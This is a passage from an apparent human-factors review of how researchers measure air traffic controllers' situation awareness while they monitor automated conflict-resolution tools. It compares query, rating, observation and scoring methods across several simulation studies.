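A tool may also take over part of the job and leave the controller the rest. In May 2015, NASA researchers tested this division of work, with software detecting conflicts and a human resolving them. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, analyses the study's hour-long runs. Eight retired en-route controllers each worked a sector with up to 18 or 22 aircraft. In one condition, they found and resolved conflicts themselves. In the other, the researchers hid all the traffic until the software detected a conflict, then displayed every aircraft with the two in conflict highlighted.

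Controllers received a yes-or-no SPAM question every three minutes. Their accuracy was between 70% and 78% and did not differ significantly between the conditions. Guessing alone would score 50%, so if controllers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about half the answers. That much guessing can easily hide a modest loss of SA. Correct answers took 7.1 seconds when the software did the searching and 6.1 seconds when the controllers did. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers doubted that it meant much. Workload was lower when the software searched.

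The hidden traffic makes even that one second hard to interpret, because controllers could not build a picture from an empty screen, whereas someone actually monitoring a tool would see the traffic the whole time. When controllers turned an aircraft to resolve a conflict, the screen went dark again once the conflict was gone, and they had to bring the display back by hand to see when to turn the aircraft back onto its route. Mercer and colleagues suggest that this encouraged controllers to use simple changes of level instead.

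The times controllers took to resolve conflicts are no clearer. In the hour-long runs, they were faster on average when the software had found the conflict (45 seconds against 68), but the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier analysis, which included runs of 20 minutes, the pattern was reversed, with 49% of resolutions coming within 30 seconds when the software searched and 59% when the controllers did. Timing also started at different points, either when the software flagged a pair or when the controller, having already thought about a pair, entered it on the keyboard.

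### Which stage of the work the tool takes over

Researchers commonly distinguish four stages at which software can help: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. If controllers build the picture by deciding what to do, automating the last two stages should harm it more than automating the first two.

*Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing* describes two experiments on this question, each with eight participants. Every participant controlled simulated traffic near an airport with each of the four stages automated, one at a time, and also entirely by hand. The experimenters froze each trial three times to test perception, comprehension and projection separately. Separate tests can distinguish a tool that leaves controllers unaware of aircraft positions from one that leaves them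 unable to foresee a conflict. However, the automation switched on and off according to the participant's workload, so the effect of automating a stage is hard to separate from the effect of workload. Eight people are also very few for comparing five ways of working.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of research on automation generally. As automation did more of the work and took over later stages of the task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Griffiths and colleagues note that some studies have not found it.

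Their own recent experiment tested intervention by dividing 204 students into two equal groups for a simplified control task. For one group, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the students judged which pairs would conflict and resolved those conflicts. For the other group, the software resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, it failed on the same six of 30 conflicts. The students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the software missed, but they did not miss significantly more of them.

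This supports the claim that someone monitoring a tool steps in later, but the cause is unclear because the researchers did not measure SA. The group with highlighting had judged pairs of aircraft throughout, so its members may simply have had more practice. Some results fit poorly with the idea that reliable tools make people inattentive. Students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust in the automation was above their own average, and less likely when their workload was above their own average. However, people have little reason to stop checking software that fails on one conflict in five, so the experiment is weak evidence about a tool that almost never fails.

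### Where the findings agree and conflict

| Study | Participants | SA itself | Detection, memory, workload or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Rodgers | 20 controllers | Many details missing, but no group in active control | No comparison of roles |
| Willems and Truitt | 16 controllers | Answers about the present took twice as long when monitoring busy traffic | Monitors recalled less and reported less workload |
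| Metzger and Parasuraman | 14 or 18 controllers | Not measured | Monitors noticed conflicts later in dense traffic; workload did not differ |
| Mercer and colleagues | 8 retired controllers | Same accuracy, answers 1 second slower without the search for conflicts | Lower workload without the search |
| Griffiths and colleagues | 204 students | Not measured | Students resolved missed conflicts 12.1 seconds later with more automation |

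In both experiments that compared controlling with pure monitoring, the disadvantage of monitoring appeared in heavy traffic. The NASA controllers had up to 22 aircraft and at times lost sight of them, yet their answers were only a second slower. Traffic load cannot explain that difference, but the task might. The NASA controllers still had to resolve every conflict, so they had to work out which levels were free and which aircraft were in the way. That would fit the idea that making decisions maintains the picture. However, this compares separate experiments with different questions, one of which had eight participants.

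Willems and Truitt found that monitoring had no effect on controllers' answers to questions about the future, whereas controllers who monitored in Metzger and Parasuraman's study were late to notice future conflicts. This may be because Willems and Truitt's questions named the two aircraft to compare, while the controllers in the other study had to find the pair themselves. If so, monitoring impairs controllers' ability to find problems more than their ability to analyse them, and questions that name the aircraft will understate the loss.

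The workload results probably differ because the monitoring controllers had different tasks. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers had to look for conflicts and report them, which is demanding, while Willems and Truitt's had no definite task beyond answering questions and the telephone.

These experiments leave the vigilance step largely untested. Most runs lasted half an hour or less, the longest lasted an hour, and questions or pauses every few minutes may have kept people alert. Newer experiments are not necessarily longer. The simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) has eight minutes of high automation, eight with roughly today's tools and eight of high automation with malfunctions. This design is useful for studying sudden changes, but it is too short to show the slow decline in attention that the argument predicts.

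None of the experiments with controllers measured whether a controller monitoring a tool knows what it is doing. Researchers asked about the traffic instead, because most of the experiments had no tool. The results give good reason to expect that controllers who only watch will have a poorer picture of busy traffic, but they don't show how much a duty to intervene or a better display would restore it.

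### Skill lost over months or years

A controller who has lost the picture can often rebuild it by studying the display, but lost skill returns only with practice. The EUROCONTROL project that Jeannot and colleagues wrote for warned that automation can degrade existing skills and require new ones. In the long run, losing skill would probably weaken the picture too, because projecting traffic is a skill.

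Short simulations cannot show this kind of loss. Willems and Truitt's controllers had been fully qualified for an average of 9.3 years and had worked traffic for nearly all of the previous 12 months. Half an hour of monitoring does not undo that much practice. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test controllers without the tool, both before it entered service and after months or years of working with it. They would have to run the same tests on colleagues who still separated traffic by hand. They would also have to brief everyone thoroughly on the traffic before each test, or they might mistake a poor picture for a lost skill.

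How much skill controllers might lose depends on which work the tool takes over. Under Maastricht's plan, controllers would still handle complex flights, so they would keep practising on the harder cases. If a tool resolved every conflict, they could practise resolving them only in the simulator. The first controllers to monitor such a tool would have years of experience with manual control, so a trial with today's controllers may overestimate how well those trained with the tool from the start would cope without it.

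## Measuring awareness by asking questions about the traffic

Most of what researchers know about monitoring comes from asking controllers questions, and the way they asked probably affected what they found. During a simulation, the researcher asks a controller a question, or query, about the current traffic and scores the answer against the simulator's record. The record covers every aircraft's position, level and instructions, so the researcher doesn't have to rely on the controller's own account of how well they are following the traffic. The two main methods are SAGAT and SPAM. EUROCONTROL adapted SPAM for simulations with automated tools and named the result SASHA_L.

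### SAGAT

Endsley's SAGAT tests what controllers can report once the traffic has disappeared from view. The researcher prepares a set of queries and then, during the run:

1. stops the simulation at a moment the controller cannot predict, and blanks the radar display and all other sources of information;
2. gives the controller an empty map of the sector on which to mark the aircraft;
3. asks further queries, for example about the aircraft's levels, which pairs are in conflict and what will happen next;
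4. restores the display and restarts the traffic from where it stopped;
5. compares the answers with the simulator's record for the moment of the stop.

In the version that Jeannot and colleagues describe, each answer is either right or wrong, with some tolerance for figures such as speed. An unanswered question counts as wrong, and all aircraft count equally. A controller who forgets an aircraft that is about to leave the sector therefore loses as many marks as one who forgets aircraft B just before its conflict with A. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin tried to correct this with a variant called SALSA. They stopped the simulation up to 13 times in 45 minutes, highlighted one aircraft each time and asked 13 questions about it. An expert then watched a replay and judged which questions had mattered at each stop, and only correct answers to those questions earned marks.

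SAGAT rests on the assumption that a controller with a good picture remembers the important parts of it, at least briefly, after the display goes blank. This is plausible for the fact that two aircraft are converging at the same level, but much less so for one aircraft's call sign. Jeannot and colleagues note that most SAGAT data consist of simple values, which a controller has the least reason to memorise.

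### SPAM

With SPAM, the traffic keeps moving and the display stays visible. The researcher phones the controller, who picks up when they have time. In some laboratories, the controller instead hears a spoken "ready" and presses a key to accept. The researcher then reads out the question, starts a timer and stops it when the controller answers.

In this procedure, researchers treat the time a controller takes to pick up as a sign of workload, and the time the controller takes to answer as the measure of SA. They normally analyse answer times only for correct answers.

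Suppose a researcher asks at three minutes whether A and B will be in conflict if nobody acts. A controller who has already noticed the pair says yes after two seconds. Another has to find both aircraft and compare their levels and courses, and says yes after nine. Both are right, and only their answer times differ. But the slower controller may also have been listening to a pilot. Letting controllers wait until they are free before they answer the telephone is meant to prevent this, but Jeannot and colleagues still list the effect of workload on answer times among SPAM's weaknesses.

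In SPAM, knowing where to find a fact is part of SA, so a quick answer from a practised glance counts as much as one from memory. SPAM's developers prefer queries about relations, such as which of two aircraft is lower, to queries about single values.

### SASHA_L

Researchers normally write SAGAT and SPAM queries in advance, but in a large simulation the conflict that a query concerns may never arise, for example because a controller in a neighbouring sector changes one aircraft's level. Jeannot and colleagues designed SASHA_L ("SA for SHAPE on-Line") to avoid this problem. SHAPE is EUROCONTROL's project on controllers and automation.

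An experienced controller sits outside the simulation room with a copy of the participant's screen, including the tool's windows, and makes up queries as the traffic develops. The instructions call for about one query every five minutes, divided roughly equally among the present traffic, the near future and the information that the tools display. For each query, the expert fills in a short form, rating how important the query was, how accurate the answer was for practical purposes, and whether the answer came too quickly, too slowly or in reasonable time. An answer that comes too quickly may be a lucky guess. The form does not record response times in seconds because the instructors whom Jeannot and colleagues consulted objected that a slow answer does not always mean poor SA.

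SASHA_L depends on the expert recognising on the spot which facts matter. This makes the queries relevant, but one person invents them, weights them and marks the answers. Two controllers in the same trial may get questions of quite different difficulty, so a comparison of two tools could reflect the expert's choice of questions.

When Jeannot and colleagues published SASHA_L in 2003, they had not been able to test it in a real-time simulation. They relied on favourable comments from controllers and instructors, and on earlier research on SPAM. They also scored the methods against their own weighted criteria, and SASHA_L came first with 12.5 points, ahead of SPAM with 9 and SAGAT with 6.5. They acknowledge that other criteria or weights might have favoured another method.

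### Writing queries for a tool that resolves conflicts

Researchers can derive queries for monitoring as Endsley and Rodgers did, by starting from the controller's goals. One goal is to keep A and B separated. While the tool handles the conflict, the controller must decide whether to step in. That depends on which conflict the tool is resolving, whether B has started to descend and whether level 340 is clear. Each of these facts can become a query if it has a single correct answer in the simulator's record. The record therefore has to include the aircraft's movements, what the tool detected and instructed, and when it did so.

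Some of SASHA_L's sample queries are about tools, but only tools that inform the controller. One asks which of two conflicts in the tool's window is more critical, and another asks what time the displayed situation refers to. When a tool acts by itself, the controller also needs to know what it has decided and what that decision changes elsewhere.

The queries below refer to the example at 4 minutes 30 seconds. The tool instructed B to descend to level 340 half a minute ago, and B is now passing level 345. The next sector had agreed to receive B at level 350.

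| | The traffic | The tool's resolution | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which is higher, A or C? (C) | What level did the tool give B? (340) | What level did the next sector agree for B? (350) |
| Comprehension | Which aircraft makes level 360 unavailable to B? (C) | Which aircraft was B in conflict with? (A) | Who outside the sector needs to know about B's new level? (The next sector) |
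| Projection | Which aircraft will reach the crossing point first? (A) | How far below A will B be when their paths cross? (1,000 feet) | If A's pilot asks for level 340 now, can you approve it? (No, A would pass 2.8 NM from B at the same level) |

Small changes in wording can spoil queries like these. "Which aircraft will pass closest to B?" is ambiguous as a test of projection, because A and C will both come within 2.8 NM of B horizontally. The question has only one answer if it specifies aircraft at B's original level.

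One query can also give away the answer to another. Asking what level the tool gave aircraft B reveals that the tool has moved B. A researcher who wants to know whether the controller noticed should first ask which aircraft the tool has instructed in the last minute, and then ask about B.

The timing of a query matters as much as its wording. A query at 3 minutes 30 seconds, before the tool acts, can test whether the controller has found the conflict independently. A query at 4 minutes 30 seconds tests whether they understand what the tool is doing about it. Asking the same controller both questions about one conflict would spoil the second, because the first draws attention to the pair of aircraft. The researcher therefore needs two similar conflicts or two groups of controllers.

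Random stops, as in standard SAGAT, would usually miss B's descent, which lasts one minute. In a half-hour run, one random stop has a 1 in 30 chance of falling within that minute, and three have about a 1 in 10 chance. Researchers studying the tool's actions have to schedule some stops during those actions and others at quiet times, so that controllers don't learn to treat a stop as a sign that something is happening.

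### Scoring the answers

Many queries offer only two possible answers, and a controller who knows nothing will get about half of those right. If a controller knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the share they get right is p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1. Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones therefore estimates how many answers the controller knew. Nine right and one wrong out of ten suggests that the controller knew eight and guessed the other two, getting one of them right.

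Two hypothetical controllers, Kim and Lee, each answer 24 queries during a run in which the tool resolves the conflict between A and B. Sixteen are about other traffic in the sector, five about the tool's resolution and three about its side effects.

| Queries | Kim | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Other traffic, 10 yes-or-no | 9 right | 6 right |
| Other traffic, 6 open | 6 right | 4 right |
| Tool's resolution, 4 yes-or-no | 2 right | 4 right |
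| Tool's resolution, 1 open | 0 right | 1 right |
| Side effects, 2 yes-or-no | 1 right | 2 right |
| Side effects, 1 open | 0 right | 1 right |
| **All 24, uncorrected** | **18 (75%)** | **18 (75%)** |
| **All 24, corrected for guessing** | **14 (58%)** | **14 (58%)** |

Kim and Lee have the same average score, even after correcting for guesses. Kim follows the rest of the sector well, but answered queries about the tool's resolution and its side effects no better than chance, and could not say which aircraft B was in conflict with. Lee knows less about the other traffic but understands what the tool is doing and why, so Lee would be much better placed to intervene in time if B failed to descend. The average does not show this difference because queries about other traffic make up two thirds of the test. A researcher should therefore report each group of queries separately, and decide before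 the trial which ones a controller must be able to answer.

Even after correcting for guesses, a handful of queries is weak evidence of what one person knows. Someone who guessed all four yes-or-no queries about the resolution would get at least two right 69% of the time and all four right 6% of the time. To establish that Kim doesn't follow the tool, the researcher would have to ask about several conflicts or rely more on open queries, which are hard to answer correctly by guessing.

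The correction also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. A controller who wrongly believes that the tool is separating B from C may get every query about A and B wrong. Their corrected score would be negative, which suggests a mistaken belief rather than a lack of knowledge. Because SAGAT counts blanks as errors, its scores don't distinguish the two. One remedy is to ask how sure people are of each answer, as in SAPS, a method for helicopter pilots that Jeannot and colleagues also reviewed. After each answer, pilots say whether they are confident, sure, not sure or guessing.

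Guessing also affects answer times. When a SPAM query has two possible answers, about half of all guesses are right, and their times are averaged with those of answers the controller knew. Since guessing can be quick, a controller who often guesses may look well informed. Reporting accuracy next to the times at least helps readers notice this.

### Do the scores reflect awareness?

Researchers check query methods mainly by testing whether scores change when a new display or task should change SA (sensitivity), and whether people with better scores control traffic better.

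Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies found a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other queries that researchers asked while the simulation ran. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. These figures are the strongest evidence against the 2003 claim by Jeannot and colleagues that there was very limited evidence of SAGAT yielding useful data. SAGAT's higher sensitivity is also a good reason to prefer it for comparing two tools, because a less sensitive method may miss a real difference.

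Endsley developed SAGAT, so she has a stake in the answer. By 2000 she was publishing from SA Technologies, a company whose website Jeannot and colleagues cite for the method. The figures may still be right, but an independent replication would carry more weight. A high rate of detected differences can also arise partly by chance. If researchers test 15 queries separately at the usual 5% threshold and nothing has really changed, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one will appear to differ. SAGAT's results are most convincing in studies that named the decisive queries in advance.

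The inventors of SPAM have also compared it with SAGAT. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tested 12 instructors with an average of almost 19 years in air traffic control. Each instructor worked half-hour scenarios by hand. In one scenario they answered six SPAM queries by telephone, and in another, six SAGAT queries on a laptop with the traffic paused. In both, three queries were about the present and three about the future.

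To measure performance, an expert graded each instructor on a form with 27 categories and counted the control actions still needed at the end of the run. A low count indicated efficient work. The grades and counts were almost unrelated, so a method could predict one but not the other. SPAM was better at predicting the grades. Its count of correct answers about the present, together with a workload rating, accounted for 53% of the variation in them, compared with 14% for SAGAT. For the number of remaining actions, SAGAT plus a workload rating accounted for 74% of the variation, compared with 13% for SPAM.

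The most useful result is that instructors who answered more of SAGAT's queries about the future correctly had fewer actions left over, while those who answered more about the present correctly had more. Four instructors who did well on the present and poorly on the future left an average of 24 actions, and two with the opposite pattern left 8. Durso and colleagues suspect that attention to the present left less for the future. These groups are too small to prove much, and the 74% would probably shrink if the study were repeated, because it had only 12 participants and a lenient threshold for including predictors. But if the effect is real, adding present and future scores together would cancel out some of the information in both.

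Someone monitoring a tool should not necessarily concentrate on the future. The tool performs the control actions, so the count of remaining actions no longer measures the human's efficiency. Noticing errors matters more, and for that the same study found a different result. In two further scenarios, the researchers planted errors, such as a pilot who did not follow an instruction, and the instructors caught about half of them. When the instructors worked alone, neither query method predicted how many they caught. When they worked with an assistant, those who had answered more of SAGAT's queries about the present correctly caught more errors, although this accounted for only 20% of the variation. Noticing that B is still at level 350 when it should be descending also depends on knowing the present.

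A 2008 experiment compared SPAM and SAGAT on a much simpler task. Twenty-one people with no experience of air traffic control guided aircraft through a game-like simulator that the FAA had developed to screen applicants. People who answered SPAM queries more slowly had more breaches of separation and airspace limits, and their response times accounted for 37% of the variation in breaches. SAGAT scores accounted for 12%, but with so few participants the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance. SPAM response times also predicted collisions and the number of aircraft that left the sector correctly. Neither method predicted delays. The participants were beginners who struggled with the task, averaging about seven breaches in 20 minutes, so the results may not apply to qualified controllers.

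*Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control* (Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2000) reports the comparison closest to monitoring a resolution tool. Ten working controllers from five American centres watched traffic in which pilots kept their own aircraft apart. The controllers could send warnings and advice, which the pilots could ignore. In every scenario, one pair of aircraft would come too close unless the controller stepped in. In half of the runs, an extra window showed the target level, heading or speed of each manoeuvring aircraft, much as a resolution tool might show its planned manoeuvres.

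With that window, controllers were far more aware of which aircraft were following their advice. But SAGAT, the live queries and the controllers' self-ratings produced such varied results that Endsley and colleagues drew no conclusion about which method was valid. They advised researchers to use whichever technique they believe best represents controllers' SA. This is candid advice from a team that included SAGAT's author, but it means a trial's result may depend on which method the researchers prefer.

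*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from several fields, found a moderate positive association between SA and performance. Because the association is only moderate, some people with good scores will still perform badly, so query scores cannot replace a test of whether controllers intervene. Practical guidance is scarce partly because reviewers have often looked at only one kind of measure, one field or one statistical property, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of existing reviews.

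### Memory, interruption and cueing

The oldest objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory, so it penalises controllers who sensibly rely on the screen instead of memorising what it shows. Durso and colleagues remark that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at recalling facts they can normally see.

Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well, which partly answers the concern that SAGAT scores mostly reflect a talent for memorising details. If they did, they ought to predict performance worse than SPAM scores do. Researchers can also limit SAGAT queries to facts that Mogford thought controllers must keep in memory, such as which pairs of aircraft to watch. FAA researchers tried a compromise called SAVANT, in which the traffic continues and the computer hides only the data the query is about. According to Jeannot and colleagues, controllers found it disruptive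 to answer on a separate screen.

The second objection is that stopping the traffic disturbs the work. Jeannot and colleagues ruled SAGAT out for EUROCONTROL's simulations partly for this reason, and expected it to interfere with workload measurements too. The controllers in Endsley and colleagues' experiment said that SAGAT might be intrusive and that live queries were not. In another comparison, 20 students reported higher workload with SAGAT than with SPAM.

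Live queries can also disrupt controllers' work, and controllers may not notice. A telephone call takes their attention away from moving aircraft, whereas a stop pauses the simulation. The instructors in Durso and colleagues' study took almost 10 seconds to pick up and another 4 to answer. An aircraft at 480 knots covers nearly 2 NM in that time. In the 2008 experiment, people given SPAM queries issued fewer commands, guided fewer aircraft out correctly and kept new arrivals waiting longer than people given SAGAT queries. However, the comparison favoured SAGAT because the researchers asked all 15 SAGAT queries at the end of the run, so they never interrupted the task.

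*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) examines the effects of live queries in more detail. Fifty psychology students worked two 16-minute scenarios in a simulated sector, each with five built-in conflicts. In the first scenario, one group received no queries, while the others received a call every two minutes with three queries. Depending on the group, these were about perception, comprehension, projection or a mixture of the three. Students without queries left the fewest conflicts unresolved, and those with projection queries left the most. Harder queries seemed to disrupt the work more, although the students did not report correspondingly higher workload.

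In the second scenario, every group received the mixed queries. The comprehension and projection groups had significantly fewer conflicts than in the first, which fits the idea that the earlier queries had interfered with their work, although practice may also have helped. The type of query a group received first had no lasting effect on its control of the traffic. The only effect that lasted was that the projection group took longer than most others to answer.

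These students had no experience and had to answer 21 queries in 16 minutes. At SASHA_L's recommended rate, they would have had about three. The researchers also cite earlier studies that took expertise or the level of automation into account and found no such interference. The danger of interference is therefore greatest when novices answer frequent, difficult queries while controlling traffic by hand. A controller who only monitors has more attention to spare, but the distraction can still matter when the tool fails and the aircraft need immediate attention.

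The third objection is that a query can cue the controller, which matters most when a researcher wants to know whether the controller has noticed a conflict. The first of SASHA_L's sample queries names two aircraft and asks whether they will be in conflict if nobody acts. This tells a controller who had overlooked the pair where to look. With SPAM or SASHA_L, they can look immediately, answer correctly and deal with the conflict, even though they noticed it only because of the query. SAGAT prevents them from looking before they answer, but they can still act on the hint when the traffic restarts.

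*Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* cites an earlier experiment in which queries about upcoming events had no consistent effect on how people handled them, which is mildly reassuring about the risk of cueing. Researchers can reduce that risk further by asking open questions, such as which pair needs watching most, and by mixing in queries about harmless pairs. They should also avoid asking about a conflict shortly before measuring how quickly the controller responds to it. In a monitoring task, regular queries of any kind may also keep a bored controller alert, and some researchers use them for that purpose.

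### Choosing a method for a monitoring task

SAGAT is the best choice for finding out whether a controller had noticed the conflict between A and B and understood why B is descending, because the controller cannot search for the answer once the display is blank. Jeannot and colleagues objected to scripted queries because controllers' earlier actions would change the traffic. This is less of a problem with an automatic tool. If the tool always responds to the same traffic in the same way, every run develops identically until someone intervenes, so a researcher can stop each one 30 seconds after the tool instructs B.

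SPAM suits long runs better, because repeated stops would break up the monotony that makes monitoring difficult. It also suits questions about facts that controllers may reasonably look up, such as B's agreed exit level. The calls have to be infrequent, and the researcher has to check that the display contains the answer. If the tool never displays which conflict it is resolving, a slow or wrong answer may reflect a poor display more than the controller's attention.

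SASHA_L is most useful in simulations with several sectors and in early trials of a new tool, when nobody yet knows what controllers will miss. An expert can ask the controller about an unexpected action by the tool within seconds. Researchers can then write fixed queries about the gaps in awareness the expert finds, and ask every controller the same queries in a later comparison.

A single trial can also combine the two methods, with a few SPAM calls during the run and one SAGAT stop at the end, when no work remains to interrupt. The controllers must not know when the run will end, or they may memorise the traffic beforehand. Researchers should report the SPAM and SAGAT results separately, because the two methods have often given different results.

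## Measuring awareness by ratings, observation and body signals

Queries interrupt the controller, and somebody has to write them to fit the traffic. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking controllers to rate their own situation awareness (SA), having an expert watch them, or recording their eye movements and brain activity. None of these methods compares the controller's beliefs with the simulator's record, so the researcher has to infer what the controller knows.

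### SART

British defence researchers developed the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) around 1990, drawing on the ideas military aircrew used to describe awareness. In the short version, the controller gives three ratings after a run, each from 1 (low) to 7 (high):

- demand (D), how much attention the situation required;
- supply (S), how much attention the controller had available;
- understanding (U), how well the controller understood the situation.

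The overall score is SA = U − (D − S), which ranges from −5 to 13. The part in brackets is the shortfall of attention, so a controller loses points when the traffic demands more attention than they can give.

Suppose a controller works a busy sector by hand and rates demand at 6, supply at 5 and understanding at 5. The score is 5 − (6 − 5) = 4. In the next run, a tool resolves the conflicts. The controller now rates demand at 2 and leaves the other two ratings unchanged, so the score rises to 5 − (2 − 5) = 8, although the controller doesn't report understanding the traffic any better. If the understanding rating had dropped from 5 to 3, the score would still have risen from 4 to 6.

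Almost any tool that takes over work will lower demand, so the SART formula favours automation regardless of what happens to the controller's picture of the traffic. Jeannot and colleagues describe SART as "confounded with workload". A person with spare attention does have a better chance of finding out what is going on, but a controller who is monitoring a tool may not use that chance. SART's developers did not design it to produce a single score, and researchers can avoid the problem by reporting its three ratings separately. Only the rating for understanding is directly about the controller's picture.

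### EUROCONTROL's questionnaire

Jeannot and colleagues rejected SART mainly because its questions are too general to yield much information about air traffic control. They wrote a questionnaire, SASHA_Q, to accompany the live queries of SASHA_L, and based it on the signs of good and failing SA that controllers had described in interviews. Controllers fill it in after each run. They answer the first nine questions on a scale from "never" to "always" or "often", and the last with one of five answers from "poor" to "very good".

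The table paraphrases the ten questions. Its last column covers how well each would work if the controller were monitoring a tool that acts by itself.

| Question | Favourable answer | Use when monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did you feel ahead of the traffic? | Always | Useful |
| 2. Could you plan your work as you wanted? | Always | Limited, because the tool does most of the planning |
| 3. Did an unexpected call from an aircraft surprise you? | Never | Useful, but leaves out surprises caused by the tool |
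| 4. Did you focus too much on one problem or area? | Never | Useful |
| 5. Did you forget to transfer any aircraft? | Never | None if the tool transfers them |
| 6. Was it hard to find an item of static information? | Never | Useful |
| 7. Did the tool give you useful information? | Always | Gives an opinion of the tool |
| 8. Did you pay too much attention to how the tool was working? | Never | Unclear, because watching the tool is now the job |
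| 9. Did the tool help you understand the situation? | Always | Gives an opinion of the tool |
| 10. How good was your SA overall? | Very good | Useful as a measure of confidence |

The published questionnaire has no scoring key. A researcher who wants a total has to assign numbers to the answers, reverse the scoring where "never" is the good answer, and decide whether opinions of the tool belong in a situation awareness score. Reporting each question separately is safer. To study monitoring, a researcher should also ask controllers whether anything the tool did surprised them.

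The controllers and instructors who commented on a draft of the questionnaire liked its everyday wording, but one instructor suspected that controllers would always deny having been surprised. Some controllers thought the first and last questions were much the same. Jeannot and colleagues published the questionnaire, like SASHA_L, without trying it in a real-time simulation.

### What controllers cannot report

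Suppose the tool and the controller both miss the conflict between A and B. When the controller later rates their own understanding, they can only compare what they noticed with what they think there was to notice, so they find no gap. Jeannot and colleagues note this objection to one self-rating scale for pilots: "ignorance is bliss". Ratings may even rank people in the wrong order, because a controller who discovers the conflict late and is shaken by it may give a lower rating than one who never discovers it.

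A run's outcome can also affect the ratings. If the tool has kept every aircraft apart, controllers may conclude that they were following events well. The controllers in Willems and Truitt's study rated their SA about the same in both roles, even though they answered more slowly when monitoring busy traffic.

Ratings still have practical advantages. They cost little and do not interrupt the work, and researchers can collect them in a working control centre, where nobody can freeze the traffic. Durso and Gronlund, whom Jeannot and colleagues quote, also argue that people's judgements of their own SA matter even when those judgements are wrong. An operator who has good SA but doesn't recognise it may mistrust the system and perform worse.

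Controllers' confidence in their own picture of the traffic can affect when they intervene. Suppose the tool has told B to descend, but at six minutes B is still at level 350. A controller who has noticed this but doubts their own picture may wait to see whether the tool reacts, and miss the last moment for an ordinary descent. Confidence can also do harm if the controller's picture leaves out the tool's latest instruction.

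Confidence ratings are therefore most useful when researchers can compare them with the accuracy of the answers. If a controller is on average 90% sure of ten answers and gets six right, their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 percentage points. Comparing the two would let researchers identify controllers who are unlikely to check a mistaken picture of the traffic, which they could not do with either measure alone.

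### Comparing ratings with other measures

Durso and colleagues included a version of SART in their study of 12 instructors. In one scenario, they stopped the traffic at set moments and had the instructors mark their demand, supply, understanding and overall SA on 51 mm lines. Understanding averaged 44 mm and overall SA 45 mm. These two ratings had a correlation of 0.88, so the instructors seem to have made little distinction between them. In other scenarios, the same instructors caught only about half of the planted errors, and their SART ratings did not predict how many they caught.

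SART predicted the expert's grades somewhat better. The supply rating and a separate rating of mental demand together accounted for 35% of the variation in those grades, but supply describes available attention rather than knowledge of the traffic.

Ratings of demand and understanding together accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of control actions left at the end of the run. Instructors who rated their understanding higher had more actions left, the opposite of what would be expected. They may have been poor judges of their own understanding, but Durso and colleagues suggest that they took "understanding" to mean understanding the present, which would match the pattern in their SAGAT answers. Twelve participants are too few to decide between these explanations.

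Jeannot and colleagues report that the extra window of planned manoeuvres had no detectable effect on SART scores in the experiment by Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues found no significant correlation between self-ratings and performance in their planning task. A higher SART score after a tool is introduced is therefore weak evidence that controllers know more about the traffic.

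### Ratings by an expert observer

An expert watching a controller can notice failures the controller is unaware of, such as an aircraft drifting off its route. Researchers at the University of Queensland developed SA/BARS, a rating scale for such observers, for Australia's air traffic control organisation. Observers answer seven questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the final score is the average. Descriptions of what a controller would do at points 1, 4 and 7 help observers apply the same standard.

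In an experiment that Jeannot and colleagues summarise, controllers also used SA/BARS to rate themselves. Their ratings agreed closely with the observers', but SA/BARS scores did not correlate with SAGAT scores. This may be because SAGAT tests memory of details that observers rightly ignore, or because observers and controllers were both judging how smoothly the session went rather than awareness. Their agreement doesn't rule out the second explanation, because both saw the same session.

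The expert's grades in the study by Durso and colleagues are also hard to interpret. His grades for the same instructor in different scenarios were mostly similar, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.81. This could mean that the instructors performed consistently, or that he formed an opinion of each one early and kept it. In the scenario with planted errors that he graded, the number of errors an instructor caught, together with the instructor's rating of time pressure, accounted for 69% of the variation in his grades. This is limited support for his judgement, because he had devised the errors and knew when to watch for them.

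Observers have far fewer signs to judge SA by when a tool does the work. The instructors whom Jeannot and colleagues interviewed said they recognised failing SA when a controller forgot to transfer an aircraft, forgot to give it its exit level or concentrated on a single problem. If the tool handles the transfers and levels, the first two signs disappear. A controller who sits quietly in front of the screen may be following every aircraft or may not be paying attention. The observer can still note whether the controller opens the tool's window for B, measures the distance between A and B or warns the planner that B will leave the sector at a different level. But a controller may follow the traffic well without doing any of these things.

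The US Navy's SALIANT method, designed for teams, suggests a way to avoid this problem. Its developers listed 24 behaviours that theory links to team SA. For each new task, researchers script events that call for a visible response, decide beforehand which responses are acceptable, and have observers record whether those responses occur. Jeannot and colleagues say that observers using the method agree well with each other, but they consider the preparation laborious.

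In the example, a researcher could have A's pilot ask for level 340 while B is descending to it. Refusing or telling the pilot to wait would be acceptable responses. The researcher could also have a colleague arrive to take over the sector, so that the controller has to brief them. This step failed before the near-collision of the DC-10 and the L-1011. Both the request and the handover are part of a controller's ordinary work, but the briefing has the further advantage that nobody has to name the aircraft, whereas a pilot's request draws attention to A just as a query would.

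### Checking that observers agree

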